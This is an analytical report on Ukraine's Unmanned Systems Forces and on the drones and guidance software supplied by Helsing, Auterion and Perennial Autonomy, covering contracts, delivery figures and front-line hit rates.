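# Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and foreign drone and autonomy companies

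## What are the Unmanned Systems Forces, and how do foreign drones reach them?

The Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) are the branch of Ukraine's armed forces that fights with aerial, ground and sea drones. Ukraine created the branch in 2024, during Russia's full-scale invasion, and was the first country to give unmanned systems their own branch. The USF work mainly with Ukrainian manufacturers. Foreign companies also send drones and guidance software to Ukraine, including Helsing of Germany, the software firm Auterion, which has American and Swiss roots, and the American drone maker Perennial Autonomy. Their announcements usually name Ukraine as the recipient, and it is often hard to establish whether the equipment then went to the USF.

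### Origin, command and size

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the branch on 6 February 2024. In his address that evening, *I signed a decree initiating the establishment of a separate branch* (2024), he listed mostly organisational tasks: staff positions for drone operations, special units, training, a way of collecting experience, and more production. *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*, a November 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the decision to how fast drone technology changes. Updates to drones and their software sometimes appear within a day or two, and an army gains little from them unless it can train crews, fit the new equipment into its operations and support it in use.

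The legal work took seven months. Savage's *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, dates the official establishment to 11 June 2024. Zelensky issued a further decree enacting the National Security and Defense Council's decision of 25 June, according to Ukrinform's *Zelensky approves NSDC decision to create Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024). Parliament then wrote the branch into the law on the armed forces with 294 votes on 3 September, and Zelensky signed the bill within two weeks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy signs law on inclusion of unmanned systems Forces in separate branches*.

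The first commander, Colonel Vadym Sukharevsky, had led a motorized brigade in the fighting for Kherson. He held the post for less than a year. *Zelensky appoints new commander of Ukraine's Marine Corps* (Hodunova, 2026) links his dismissal to reported disagreements with Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief. Sukharevsky then served for more than a year as a deputy commander on the eastern front, until Zelensky appointed him commander of the Marine Corps on 4 December 2026.

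Major Robert Brovdi (call sign "Madyar") took over the USF in June 2025. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) still listed him as commander on 30 November 2026. Brovdi came to the army from the grain trade. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia*, he volunteered as a private in 2022, started a drone team with savings and donations, and later held the units under him to unusually strict accounting of results. That first team grew into the 414th Brigade, one of the branch's best-known units.

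The Unmanned Systems Forces' website lists their tasks as reconnaissance and targeting, strikes, logistics, air defence, training and developing new technology. According to Kyiv Post, Brovdi ranks creating a buffer zone that Russian attackers cannot cross as the main combat task, and strikes deep inside Russia as the second. A unit called the 1st Center carries out most of those long-range strikes.

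Responsibility for deep strikes is shifting somewhat. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026) reported on 6 December that Ukraine is setting up a permanent staff body to plan and carry out these strikes, replacing a temporary joint centre. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Syrskyi's successor as commander-in-chief, said the change would not reduce the USF or alter how their units fight. He also said the military might form additional units for medium- and long-range strikes, but did not say which service they would belong to. Several foreign companies build drones for those ranges.

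Estimates of the branch's size vary. Reports from its first month put it at around 3,000 soldiers. At the end of October 2025 Brovdi announced a drive to grow from 15,000 to 30,000, which Kyiv Post equated with a rise from 2% to 5% of armed forces of about 600,000 (though 2% would be 12,000). The defence ministry was still seeking 15,000 more people in a release of 29 April 2026, reported by Army Technology, and the branch's own site advertised 15,000 vacancies that summer. In June 2026 the headline of *Сили безпілотних систем*, from Радіо Свобода (Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service), put the USF at 2.5% of military personnel, again about 15,000, so the doubling had probably not happened by then. Estimates of 40,000 to 80,000 also circulate, but they would make the branch 7% to 13% of a force of 600,000, which matches none of the official percentages.

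The figures may vary partly because the USF as a branch is not quite the same as the "USF grouping", the formation that fights at the front. The ministry made its Drone Line project, a 2025 scheme to build up the most effective drone units, part of the grouping, and one of those units belongs to the State Border Guard Service.

By Ukraine's own count, the branch accounts for a large share of the country's battlefield results for its size. The President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production*, an account of a briefing that Brovdi gave Zelensky in November 2025, credits the USF with 35% of the destruction and damage to Russian personnel and other targets. Укрінформ's *Сили безпілотних систем за жовтень можуть дати 40% усіх ліквідацій противника* (2026), from the Ukrainian-language service of the state news agency, reported a forecast that the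 USF could account for 40% of all Russian soldiers killed in October 2026. The President of Ukraine's *Unmanned Systems Forces Are a Fundamental Guarantor of Ukraine’s Security* (2026) reports that Zelensky, on the first official USF Day, cited more than 356,000 targets struck in a year. Brovdi's figure for autumn 2026 was 50,266 Russian soldiers killed or wounded. Militarnyi notes that Ukraine verified those strikes in DELTA, the military's situational awareness system. That check is meaningful but internal, and no outside body has confirmed any of these figures.

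### Four supply routes

Foreign drones can reach Ukrainian units in several ways, and different parties often handle the contract, the funding and the choice of unit.

Donor governments tend to fund the largest orders for foreign drones, as Germany has for Helsing's strike drones. Either the donor's defence ministry buys the drones from the manufacturer and gives them to Ukraine as military aid, or Ukraine signs the contract and the donor pays. Some donors pool their money instead, as in the Drone Coalition, a group of countries led by Latvia and Britain that runs joint competitive tenders. Once Ukraine has the drones, the General Staff normally distributes them according to need at the front. A donor may know which brigades received its drones, but it rarely publishes the list.

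Ukraine also buys drones itself. The Defence Procurement Agency, an arm of the defence ministry, signs the contracts and pays from the state budget, which sometimes includes partners' money. A foreign drone usually has to pass the ministry's approval procedure before the agency can order it in quantity. Under the older system, the General Staff sets the requirement and allocates what arrives. Since 2025 units have had more say, because they can choose equipment in online marketplaces while the state pays the supplier. Under a related scheme, units earn points for strikes proven on video and exchange the points for drones. This should favour the Unmanned Systems Forces, which describe their 414th Brigade as a leader in verified combat points. It also lets the people who fly the drones choose them, so their orders are better evidence of what crews want than a donor's shipments are.

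Trials are the quickest way for a newcomer to get its drones to Ukrainian units. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, opened a programme called Test in Ukraine to foreign companies in July 2025. A company applies, sends its product and trains the users, often online. Brave1 and the military find a Ukrainian unit, which tries the product in combat conditions and reports back. The company generally bears the cost. Some firms skip the programme and go straight to a brigade commander they know. Private money can also go directly to the forces. Kyiv Post mentions leaflets, dropped on a Russian border town, with codes that led to USF fundraising pages. Trials and gifts often produce the best evidence of a tie to a particular unit, since the unit may talk about them. They are poor evidence of scale, because testing ten drones does not mean a brigade has adopted the system.

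The newest route is production abroad. Build with Ukraine, which Zelensky announced in June 2025, is an intergovernmental framework for making Ukrainian-designed weapons in partner countries, out of reach of most Russian missiles. The governments agree on the terms, including exports of Ukrainian technology, and then a Ukrainian firm and a foreign one sign a joint venture. The Ukrainian side contributes a combat-tested design, and the foreign side contributes some mix of premises, capital, components and software. Auterion has entered ventures of this kind. The partner government is usually expected to buy the drones for Ukraine's forces. Much as with ordinary military aid, the drones go to the Ukrainian military, which allocates them. Deliveries may not follow soon after a venture is signed, because the factory may not have a funded order yet.

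Whichever of these routes a drone takes, the word "Ukraine" in an announcement doesn't identify its user. The Navy, the Marine Corps, the Air Force, the National Guard and most ground brigades have their own drone units. In October 2026 the Ground Forces also presented their "Drone Forces", a name easily confused with that of the USF. Укрінформ's *У Сухопутних військах ЗСУ створили Дронові сили* (2026) describes them as an integrated system rather than a separate branch. If the USF cause 35% of the damage, other units cause 65%, so a drone sent "to Ukraine" may well have gone to one of them. A drone with a range of 100 km is arguably likelier than most to end up with the USF, given the branch's part in long-range strikes, but without evidence about the shipment itself, this remains a reasonable guess.

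This report therefore counts a tie to the branch as documented only when a source names the branch or one of its units. It describes all other deliveries only as deliveries to Ukraine.

### A strike mission, step by step

Companies describe their products as "autonomous", "AI-enabled" or "resistant to jamming", but these words can refer to quite different software. Following one mission from start to finish helps to tell them apart. Suppose a crew has a strike drone, which carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits (manufacturers also call it a loitering munition or a one-way attack drone). The target is a military truck thought to be somewhere along a road 60 km behind the front. This would be a mid-range strike, a term that covers targets from tens of kilometres to about 200 km away.

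The crew enters a route and a search area, then launches the drone from a catapult or straight off the ground, depending on the model. Guidance software contributes little at this stage because it can't save a drone with a faulty motor or a bad launch.

A drone normally uses satellite navigation to find its way to the search area, but the signals are very faint by the time they reach the earth, and a jammer on the ground can drown them out with radio noise. Jamming can also cut the drone's control link. Midcourse guidance compensates for the loss of satellite navigation. In one common design, software matches roads, rivers and field edges in images from a downward-facing camera to a stored map, then corrects the drone's estimated position. Between matches, the drone relies on its motion sensors, whose errors add up with distance. Snow, open water, low cloud and large uniform fields all make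 matching harder.

Once the drone is over the road, the operator or software has to find the truck. Without software, the operator searches a video picture that may be grainy or freeze for seconds at a time. Visual target acquisition software marks possible targets in the picture, for instance by drawing a box around anything shaped like a vehicle. If it runs on the drone, jamming does not stop it, but the operator sees the marks only if the video link works. The software can also mistake a wreck, a decoy or a farmer's lorry for the target.

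Next, the operator looks at the marked object and either confirms it or rejects it and continues the search. This step depends most on the radio link, because the drone has to send the picture back and receive the decision. Relay drones and satellite connections can keep the link alive at longer distances. If it still fails, the drone can break off, wait for the signal to return, or attack on an earlier approval. Earlier approval is fairly simple for a fuel depot, whose position and appearance the operator can check before launch, but much harder to justify for a truck, which moves and looks like other trucks. A drone that can find a vehicle and steer into it has most of the technical means to skip the confirmation, so keeping a person in the decision depends on how the manufacturer and the military set the system up.

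Once the target is confirmed, the drone dives. As it loses height, hills, trees and buildings begin to block the radio signal, and interference from any jammer near the target gets stronger. The pilot of a simple FPV drone, a small craft flown through its own camera feed, often loses the picture in the last seconds and misses. Terminal guidance software takes over at this stage, tracking the chosen target in the camera image and steering towards it even if the link is gone. The software does not select the target, and it can lose track of it in smoke or under trees.

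Drones can also avoid jamming more simply, by unwinding a fibre-optic cable that carries their video and commands. The USF began using such drones around the start of 2025. The cable limits how far the drone can fly and takes up part of its payload, so mid-range strikes rely mostly on software, where the differences between products matter a good deal. A drone with terminal guidance but no jam-resistant navigation for the midcourse may hold its target well in the last kilometre, but never get that far if a jammer disables its navigation 30 km earlier.

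## How have Helsing's strike drones performed in Ukraine?

Helsing's drones did badly in their first documented front-line tests, in 2025. Crews who flew them in 2026 describe better results, but the figures are rough and come mostly from interviews and state-media videos. Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021 to bring AI into European weapons, has supplied two German-funded models of strike drone, the HF-1 and the newer HX-2.

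### Contracts and deliveries

Under a 2024 deal, Helsing was to supply 4,000 HF-1s, a fairly simple drone that it developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. The German government's aid list of January 2025 included 600 of them, according to Rozouvan's Janes report *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine*. By July 2025 Helsing had delivered 1,950, according to its manager Simon Brünjes, quoted in Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine’s defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions*. HF-1 deliveries seem to have mostly stopped after that, since a Bloomberg report of January 2026, summarised by Kyiv Post, still put them at around half of the order.

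In February 2025 Helsing announced that it was making 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine. In *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*, Rozouvan cites a source with direct knowledge who expected some variants to contain Ukrainian components. Later that year the parties were converting the HF-1 contract to replace the remaining HF-1s with HX-2s. Accounts of the reason differ. According to Kyiv Post, critics in Ukraine found the HF-1 ineffective and too expensive. Helsing said the contract had provided for the switch from the beginning.

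If the rest of the first contract moved to the new model, Ukraine would be due roughly 8,000 HX-2s. RBC-Ukraine's *Germany supplying Ukraine with drones similar to Russia's Lancet* (2025) gives a higher figure from industry sources, 10,000 HX-2s in two orders. That is the sum of 4,000 and 6,000, so it may include the HF-1s Helsing had already delivered.

It is harder to establish how many HX-2s have arrived. In January 2026 Helsing said it was delivering several hundred a month, and there does not seem to be a more recent rate or a public total. In July 2026 Demirel (2026), in *ABD basını*, relayed a New York Times report that Helsing's German factory had made thousands for Ukraine's army. MilitaryLeak (2025), a minor defence site, reported that the factory was making 450 a month in mid-2025 and could reach 1,000. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 and the rate held from January to November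 2026, Helsing would have delivered between 3,300 and 5,500 in that period. This rough estimate suggests that the company may still have been filling existing orders at the end of the year.

These sources name Ukraine or its army as the recipient of Helsing's drones. The evidence that the drones reached the Unmanned Systems Forces comes from the units that tested and flew them.

### What the HX-2 is meant to do

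The HX-2 is a 12 kg electric drone with X-shaped wings and four motors. Crews launch it from a catapult. Militarnyi's *WELT* gives its top speed as 220 km/h and its range, according to Helsing, as up to 100 km. Soldiers who fly it told the Ukrainian military channel Armia TV that its range is 70 to 80 km with a 2.5 kg warhead, according to WP Tech's *Jeszcze niedawno były uważane za złom z Niemiec* (2026).

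When Helsing (2024) unveiled the HX-2, it promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" and the ability to fly in swarms. A separate program, Altra, is meant to let one soldier direct several HX-2s at once. Kyiv Post's summary of the Bloomberg report lists three AI functions that both Helsing models were supposed to have: midcourse guidance, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance. As described, the software handles almost the whole mission after launch, except for the pilot's approval of the target.

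### The 2025 tests

In July 2025 the HX-2 was in Ukraine for qualification, the checks a weapon has to pass before regular use. Brünjes told journalists, including one from Janes, that the process would take only a few more weeks. By 20 November 2025, the date on a German Defence Ministry presentation that Bloomberg later obtained, the drone was having problems.

According to the presentation, only 25% of the HX-2s launched successfully in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Both the HX-2 and the HF-1 lacked the components needed for all three AI functions. About 40% of the delivered HF-1s were still in Ukrainian storage, or about 780 drones if the July total of 1,950 still held. Because Ukraine was short of strike drones, a stock that large suggests that units were not competing for the HF-1, though there could be ordinary reasons for it, such as a shortage of trained crews.

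Bloomberg also spoke to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones had performed. According to Militarnyi, three sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult. Kutielieva and Balachuk report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that three sources also described Russian jamming that cut the link between drone and operator. A manufacturer can probably repair a catapult in weeks, and a faulty one reveals little about the drone's software. Helsing designed that software to solve the problem of losing the link to jamming, but such losses would be no surprise in drones delivered without the relevant parts.

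Some accounts of these tests name the 1st Separate Center instead of the 14th Regiment, but they are the same unit. Brovdi, the USF commander, announced the regiment's expansion into the 1st Separate Unmanned Systems Center in early October 2025, according to ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025). The change was complete by late December, when ArmyInform's *the 14th Regiment has become the 1st Separate Center* (2025) described the new center as part of the USF. The German presentation took place between those dates and used the old name. The tests are therefore a documented link between Helsing and the USF, through the unit responsible for most of the branch's long-range strikes.

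The German newspaper Welt reported on a different document, which Ukraine had submitted to the German Defence Ministry. According to Militarnyi's summary, the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases, or 36%. The misses were mostly due to technical problems rather than Russian air defences: unstable video, limited target acquisition, and touch controls so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres in flight. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36% hit rate to Russian jamming. Both explanations may be partly right, since jamming is a common cause of unstable video.

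Fourteen attempts are too few to estimate the drone's hit rate precisely. Even if they were typical of its use at the time, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%. The result is hard to reconcile with a hit rate of 90% under the same conditions.

The launch rate and the hit rate also should not be multiplied, because the documents most likely cover different flights or count them differently. Their product, 9%, would be the share of attempted launches that ended in a hit if Welt's 14 cases were successful launches from the same tests. If the 14 cases include failed launches, the two figures cannot describe the same attempts, because a 25% launch rate would have put only three or four drones in the air, and five hit their targets.

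### Helsing's reply

Helsing (2026) responded on the day Bloomberg published. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2, and that the unit that had recently tested the drone at the front wanted more than 1,000 more. It also said that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for front-line use and added it to a central army ordering system. Helsing told Bloomberg that it did not know of the presentation and rejected the claim that many HX-2s failed on take-off, but it does not seem to have given its own launch success rate.

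The German ministry's response was narrower. A spokeswoman said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. That lowers the presentation's standing as an official judgement but does not contradict the test results. The document came from a unit reporting to General Gunter Schneider, head of the ministry's armed forces department, whose staff had good reason to follow drones that Germany was paying for. Ukraine declined to comment on classified information.

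The dispute over orders is partly about the difference between a request and an order. Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders and that Germany would not place another until Ukraine showed interest. Helsing replied that units had requested the drone. Both accounts could be true, because a brigade can request a drone without anyone having signed or funded a contract for it. The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* cites Helsing as saying that the army had "placed orders" for more than 1,000, but Helsing's own statement says that the testing unit requested them, and does not name the unit. If it was the 1st Center, the unit either saw promise in a drone that had mostly failed to launch or had since tried a better version.

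Helsing also argued that the HX-2 had scored hit rates at or near 100% in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, supports the German claim, citing press reports that the HX-2 hit in all 17 launches in a secret comparative trial at the Munster training area in October 2025. Seventeen launches is also a small sample, but the 95% interval for the hit rate starts at about 82%. That is well above the top of the range for Welt's 14 cases, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

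Conditions probably explain much more of it. On a training range, nobody shoots at the crew, the target area is known, and the drones have not spent weeks in a dugout. Jamming also makes a difference, though trials can include it. American and British troops tested the HX-2 under electronic warfare in Lithuania in spring 2026, and it hit 15 of 17 targets (88%), according to RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. This is good evidence that the drone can cope with some jamming. It is less clear how closely the exercise reproduced the jamming around Pokrovsk, where operators keep changing their methods to defeat Ukrainian drones.

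Later trials have also gone well. In *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, Höller (2026) reported, citing the German procurement office, that two German strike drone types passed live-fire tests in November 2026. The HX-2 was among the drones tested. There is now little doubt that it can hit a target on a range, but how often it hits targets in Ukraine remains an open question.

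### The front in 2026

There are signs of combat use from February 2026. Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Complaining About German HX-2 Drone Strikes* reports that a Russian Telegram channel for drone developers published a photograph of HX-2 wreckage and complained of strikes on repair crews behind the lines. The Russian side had no obvious reason to promote a German product, so the post is useful confirmation that the drones were flying and causing concern, though it doesn't show how many missed.

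The most detailed independent account is DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), published in July and based on a March visit to a crew near Pokrovsk. The crew chose a clear day and planned to fly several dozen kilometres into occupied territory to attack Russian supply routes. On the first attempt, the motor did not start. The drone had failed to connect to the ground station, which the unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, called an occasional problem with this type. It took off on the second attempt, but clouds had moved in, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew had to abort the flight. On the next deployment, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck and later showed DW the video.

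DW does not name the crew's unit, but it was very probably the 59th Assault Brigade, which holds a section of the front and belongs to the USF. Gusiev's *Serg Marco*, an interview for the Ukrainian magazine Babel, introduces Karpyuk as senior sergeant of a drone company in that brigade. If the crew was from the 59th, the brigade would be a second USF unit with the HX-2.

The visit also provided evidence about the missing AI components. The crew's commander, call sign "Black", said that the HX-2 could find targets by itself and fly on autonomously once the pilot had confirmed one, although it could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. So by March 2026 at least some HX-2s had working target acquisition and terminal guidance. Midcourse guidance is less certain, because if a pilot cannot navigate under cloud, the drone may lack it or its camera may be unable to see the ground.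 Black also said that the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare, whereas Helsing had advertised "full" resistance.

Accounts from the summer describe more routine use. Soldiers of the 59th told Armia TV that they usually flew about six strike missions a day, and more when the Russians were active, but that fog made the drone much less effective, according to WP Tech. Its reporter concluded that newer batches were apparently free of the early faults. In a UNITED24 Media film, soldiers from the brigade said that about 80% of launched drones hit their targets, including a rocket launcher parked far behind the front. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, a repost of a German trade article about the film, adds that the soldiers attributed the other 20% to faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss. Since the failures include bad launches,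 the 80% appears to cover every attempt. If so, the hit rate was well above the 2025 launch rate, when the drone could launch only a quarter of the time.

That would be a remarkable recovery, but the claim deserves some caution. The 80% figure is a spoken estimate, not a count, and a state outlet has little reason to film a donor's drone failing. More importantly, the favourable reports come largely from one brigade. The 59th was the source for the film and the Armia TV interview, and was very probably the brigade DW visited. It had already flown the HF-1 and had a direct support chat with Helsing. A brigade with less practice and less attention from the manufacturer might do worse. The film also shows crews training on the HX-2 at the 411th "Hawks", another USF unit, so experience with the drone is spreading.

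The HX-2 could plausibly still improve. Karpyuk said the HF-1 also performed poorly at first, but that after Helsing responded to the crews' feedback, it hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. He wanted to keep working with the HX-2. The soldiers in the film praised Helsing's round-the-clock support and mainly asked for a larger warhead.

Helsing was more guarded than its users. It told DW that HX-2s had "not flown in sufficient numbers at the front" for a fundamental assessment of their wartime performance, and that it was still adapting them to Russian jamming. It did not answer a question from late April about the current hit rate. But in October 2026 an industry source told Janes that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*).

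The two claims are much easier to reconcile if most of the missions came after the spring. "Thousands" means at least 2,000 missions, which at a steady pace over the year would average more than five a day, or around 1,000 by late April. That would have been far more than needed to learn something about the drones' performance, since even 100 recorded flights are enough to estimate a hit rate to within about ten percentage points. But a group flying six missions a day, the pace the 59th described, would complete about 1,000 from May to mid-October, so two such groups could account for 2,000. Helsing's deliveries could have supplied that many drones.

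Use of the drones therefore most likely started slowly and rose sharply in the summer of 2026. That still depends on what the source meant by a "mission", which might include a failed launch or an aborted flight like the one DW watched. The total also doesn't measure hits. Helsing could also have meant that conditions at the front change too quickly for a lasting verdict, which is true of every drone in this war. But that doesn't fit well with its statement in January that the HX-2 had been "successfully tested in frontline operations".

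### Demand for a drone without Starlink

The same industry source said that demand for the HX-2 was growing among units near the Russian border, because of its radio link more than its AI. Many of Ukraine's longer-range drones connect to their pilots through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which does not work in Russia. The source said that Russian jamming also blocked Starlink around the occupied city of Donetsk. The HX-2 uses its own radio link instead. According to the source, users praised it for reaching targets near Donetsk that other drones could not, and being "Starlink-free" gave them complete control.

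Using a link that SpaceX does not run is an advantage in principle, because the company cannot switch it off or restrict it. In October, SpaceX's speed limit on moving terminals disrupted some Ukrainian drones. But terrain and jamming can still block a radio link, and the crew near Pokrovsk considered the HX-2 vulnerable to jamming. Helsing has not disclosed how its link works, so the claim is difficult to check.

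Janes describes its source only as being from the defence industry, but someone who speaks of "our end-users" presumably works for Helsing or a partner. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) changed the attribution to sources in Ukraine's defence ministry, which would make the claim look much stronger than it is. The article also reports a warning from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that independent confirmation was hard to find.

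Even if the figures are accurate, the HX-2 accounts for a modest share of Ukraine's mid-range strikes. 24 Канал reports that Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet strike drones in the three summer months of 2026, or over 3,300 a month. If "thousands" of HX-2 missions meant 5,000 in a year, the HX-2's monthly average would be about an eighth of the Hornet's.

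## What do Auterion and Perennial Autonomy supply, and what does the operator still decide?

Auterion sells the computer and software that other companies build into their drones, while Perennial Autonomy makes whole drones. Each has reportedly sent Ukraine tens of thousands of systems, far more than Helsing has. Both companies say a person chooses every target and the software helps find the target or follows it to impact. The evidence for this is weakest for Perennial's Hornet, the drone Ukraine uses most for mid-range strikes.

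### What a Skynode kit does

Lorenz Meier founded Auterion in Switzerland in 2017, after creating Pixhawk and MAVLink, which are widely used in drone electronics and software. The company first worked mainly on commercial drones, according to Biggs (2026) in *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*. It is now based in Arlington, Virginia, and has large offices in Munich and Zurich.

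Auterion's main product for Ukraine is Skynode S, a computer combined with a flight controller, which keeps the drone stable in the air (Auterion, 2024). A "strike kit" consists of this computer with Auterion's software, a camera and a radio module, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Katsimon (2025) in *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones*. A drone maker can fit the kit to an ordinary FPV drone.

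Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, explains that the kit mainly provides terminal guidance towards a target the operator has marked in the camera picture. Auterion (2025) says the software can follow moving targets from up to a kilometre away. At 100 km/h a drone covers that kilometre in 36 seconds, which includes the stretch where pilots of simpler drones tend to lose the picture. Auterion calls the equipped drones "resistant" to jamming, which is more accurate than the claim in Katsimon's article that they are impossible to jam, because a jammer can still stop the drone before the pilot has marked a target.

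### Auterion's four deals

By July 2025 Auterion had sent Ukraine several thousand systems. That month it announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million for 33,000 kits, as part of American military aid. Katsimon reported that the kits were due by the end of 2025, but the company promised in its release only that shipments would begin that year.

Reuters quoted Meier as saying that all 33,000 have arrived (Bryan-Low, *Germany funds 50,000 strike drones for Ukraine, source says*, 2026). Neither government seems to have confirmed this. In his post *50,000 Drones. A new Era for Auterion and the whole Western industry*, Meier counts the 33,000 towards the 100,000 drones that Auterion would help deliver in 2026, so the deliveries probably ran past the deadline.

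The next order was for 50,000 Shrikes, FPV drones made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall and in use since 2023. Deliveries began in July 2026. A source told Reuters that Germany was paying, and SkyFall confirmed German involvement. Meier put the value at about €90 million but would say only that the money came from a European country. The German and Ukrainian defence ministries declined to comment. Auterion (2026) holds the contract, and workers in Germany combine its computers with SkyFall's drones.

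On 20 November the two companies said they had delivered more than 50,000 Shrikes to Ukrainian forces, according to EconoTimes' *SkyFall, Auterion Plan German Drone Factory To Supply Ukraine* (2026). That would complete the order in a little over four months, which is plausible because Meier had said in July that production was nearly finished.

The two contracts work out at about $1,500 per kit and €1,800 (about $2,050) per Shrike. According to Meier, the Shrike price covers the drone, its Skynode, ground control stations and programme overhead, but not the warhead. He puts the cheapest manually flown Ukrainian drones at around $400, also without a warhead. The $1,650 difference is close to the price of a kit, which suggests that the Pentagon ordered kits, as the 2025 release said, rather than drones, as Reuters reported.

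At five times the price, a guided drone has to hit about five times as often to cost the same per hit. It can do that if the basic drone hits one time in ten, but not if the basic drone hits more than one time in five. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Auterion, since each miss also wastes a warhead and a crew's time, and the $400 probably excludes ground stations. The company does not seem to have published a hit rate for the guided Shrikes. Its release lists a helicopter and a rocket launcher among the Shrike's confirmed targets, but the release dates from the week deliveries began, so these hits are little evidence of how well the new software works.

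Auterion's third deal is for much larger drones. In February 2026 it formed a joint venture with Airlogix, a Ukrainian manufacturer, to build more than 5,000 a year in Germany. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Auterion, Airlogix to produce 5,000 UASs annually as part of JV* that Ukraine had already requested thousands and allowed the technology to be exported. A German-funded contract followed in April. Auterion (2026) described both models as mid-range at the time, but the German news agency dpa-AFX later reported in *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026) that one could fly up to 1,500 km, which would make it a deep-strike weapon.

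Production near Munich had begun by 3 September 2026, and the venture expects to complete the order of more than 5,000 drones by mid-2027. The agency's industry sources valued the order at about €300 million, or at most €60,000 per drone. Resilience Media, a defence technology outlet, gives $300 million, which would be about 12% less at July's exchange rate. Any per-drone figure is an average of two quite different models. The companies have not published each model's price or said whether the total includes warheads, launch equipment or the cost of setting up the factory.

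In the newest deal, Auterion and SkyFall agreed on 20 November 2026 to form a joint venture under Build with Ukraine, at a Berlin forum attended by Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi. The planned factory would make Shrikes first, and later interceptors and longer-range strike drones. According to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes, an industry source said Germany would contribute at least €100 million and commit to ordering drones. Neither the companies nor the government had announced an order, and the partners had not disclosed the factory's location, capacity or starting date.

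Auterion's 2026 total probably includes other deals. The kits, the Shrikes and the Airlogix order add up to around 88,000, and many of the Airlogix drones are not due until 2027, which leaves at least 12,000 of Meier's 100,000 unaccounted for. In all of these accounts, the recipient is Ukraine's government, its armed forces or unnamed "Ukrainian units". Some of the drones have very likely reached the Unmanned Systems Forces (USF), but Auterion has no documented tie to the branch.

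### Perennial Autonomy's drones

A source close to Perennial Autonomy told Janes in April 2026 that the USF had received tens of thousands of the company's Bumblebee drones (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). The source did not give the period or an exact number, and someone close to the manufacturer has an interest in reporting a large number. Still, it is rare for anyone to name the USF as the recipient of a foreign drone on this scale.

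Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded Perennial Autonomy. The company has also used the names White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat, and kept a low profile under most of them. As Swift Beat, it signed an agreement with Ukraine in July 2025. Zelensky's office said the company would supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year, with interceptors as a priority. The quantities reported since are much smaller, though there is no public total for all its models.

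The Bumblebee is an FPV quadcopter whose software highlights soldiers, vehicles, bunkers and other drones in the pilot's video feed and guides the final attack. According to the drone news site DroneXL's summary of a New York Times investigation by C. J. Chivers, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and pilots reported thousands more since. Those numbers are well below the tens of thousands of drones later reported as sent, so use may have grown quickly, or many drones may have been in storage.

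A sales pamphlet that Chivers obtained claims a direct-hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee. DroneXL's summary does not say how many attacks the figure covers or whether failed launches count. Reports by Russian specialists are better evidence of the drone's resistance to jamming. One report on a captured Bumblebee described it as able to operate without radio signals, and another concluded that no effective countermeasures existed. Soldiers could still shoot it down. A direct hit also does not always stop the target. In April 2025 an armoured vehicle kept moving after one Bumblebee struck it, until a second one immobilised it.

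Perennial's Hornet (unrelated to the European company Destinus's drone of the same name) has fixed wings and flies much further. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), a Militarnyi article based largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, gives it a take-off weight of about 15 kg and a warhead of up to 4.5 kg. The drone has been in use since spring 2025. Julian Röpke, an analyst at the German newspaper Bild, estimates that it costs under €5,000. If that is right, Ukraine could have at least 12 Hornets for the maximum average price of one Airlogix drone, though the larger Airlogix model can reach targets beyond the Hornet's range.

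Estimates of the Hornet's range have risen. The pamphlet advertised more than 90 miles (145 km), Shumlianskyi reports attacks up to 160 km from the front, and a defence source told Janes that the range was over 200 km. The same source said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). Rozouvan places all these strikes "inside Russia", but much of the wreckage and video that Shumlianskyi discusses concerns supply routes in occupied Ukraine, so the total may well include strikes there too.

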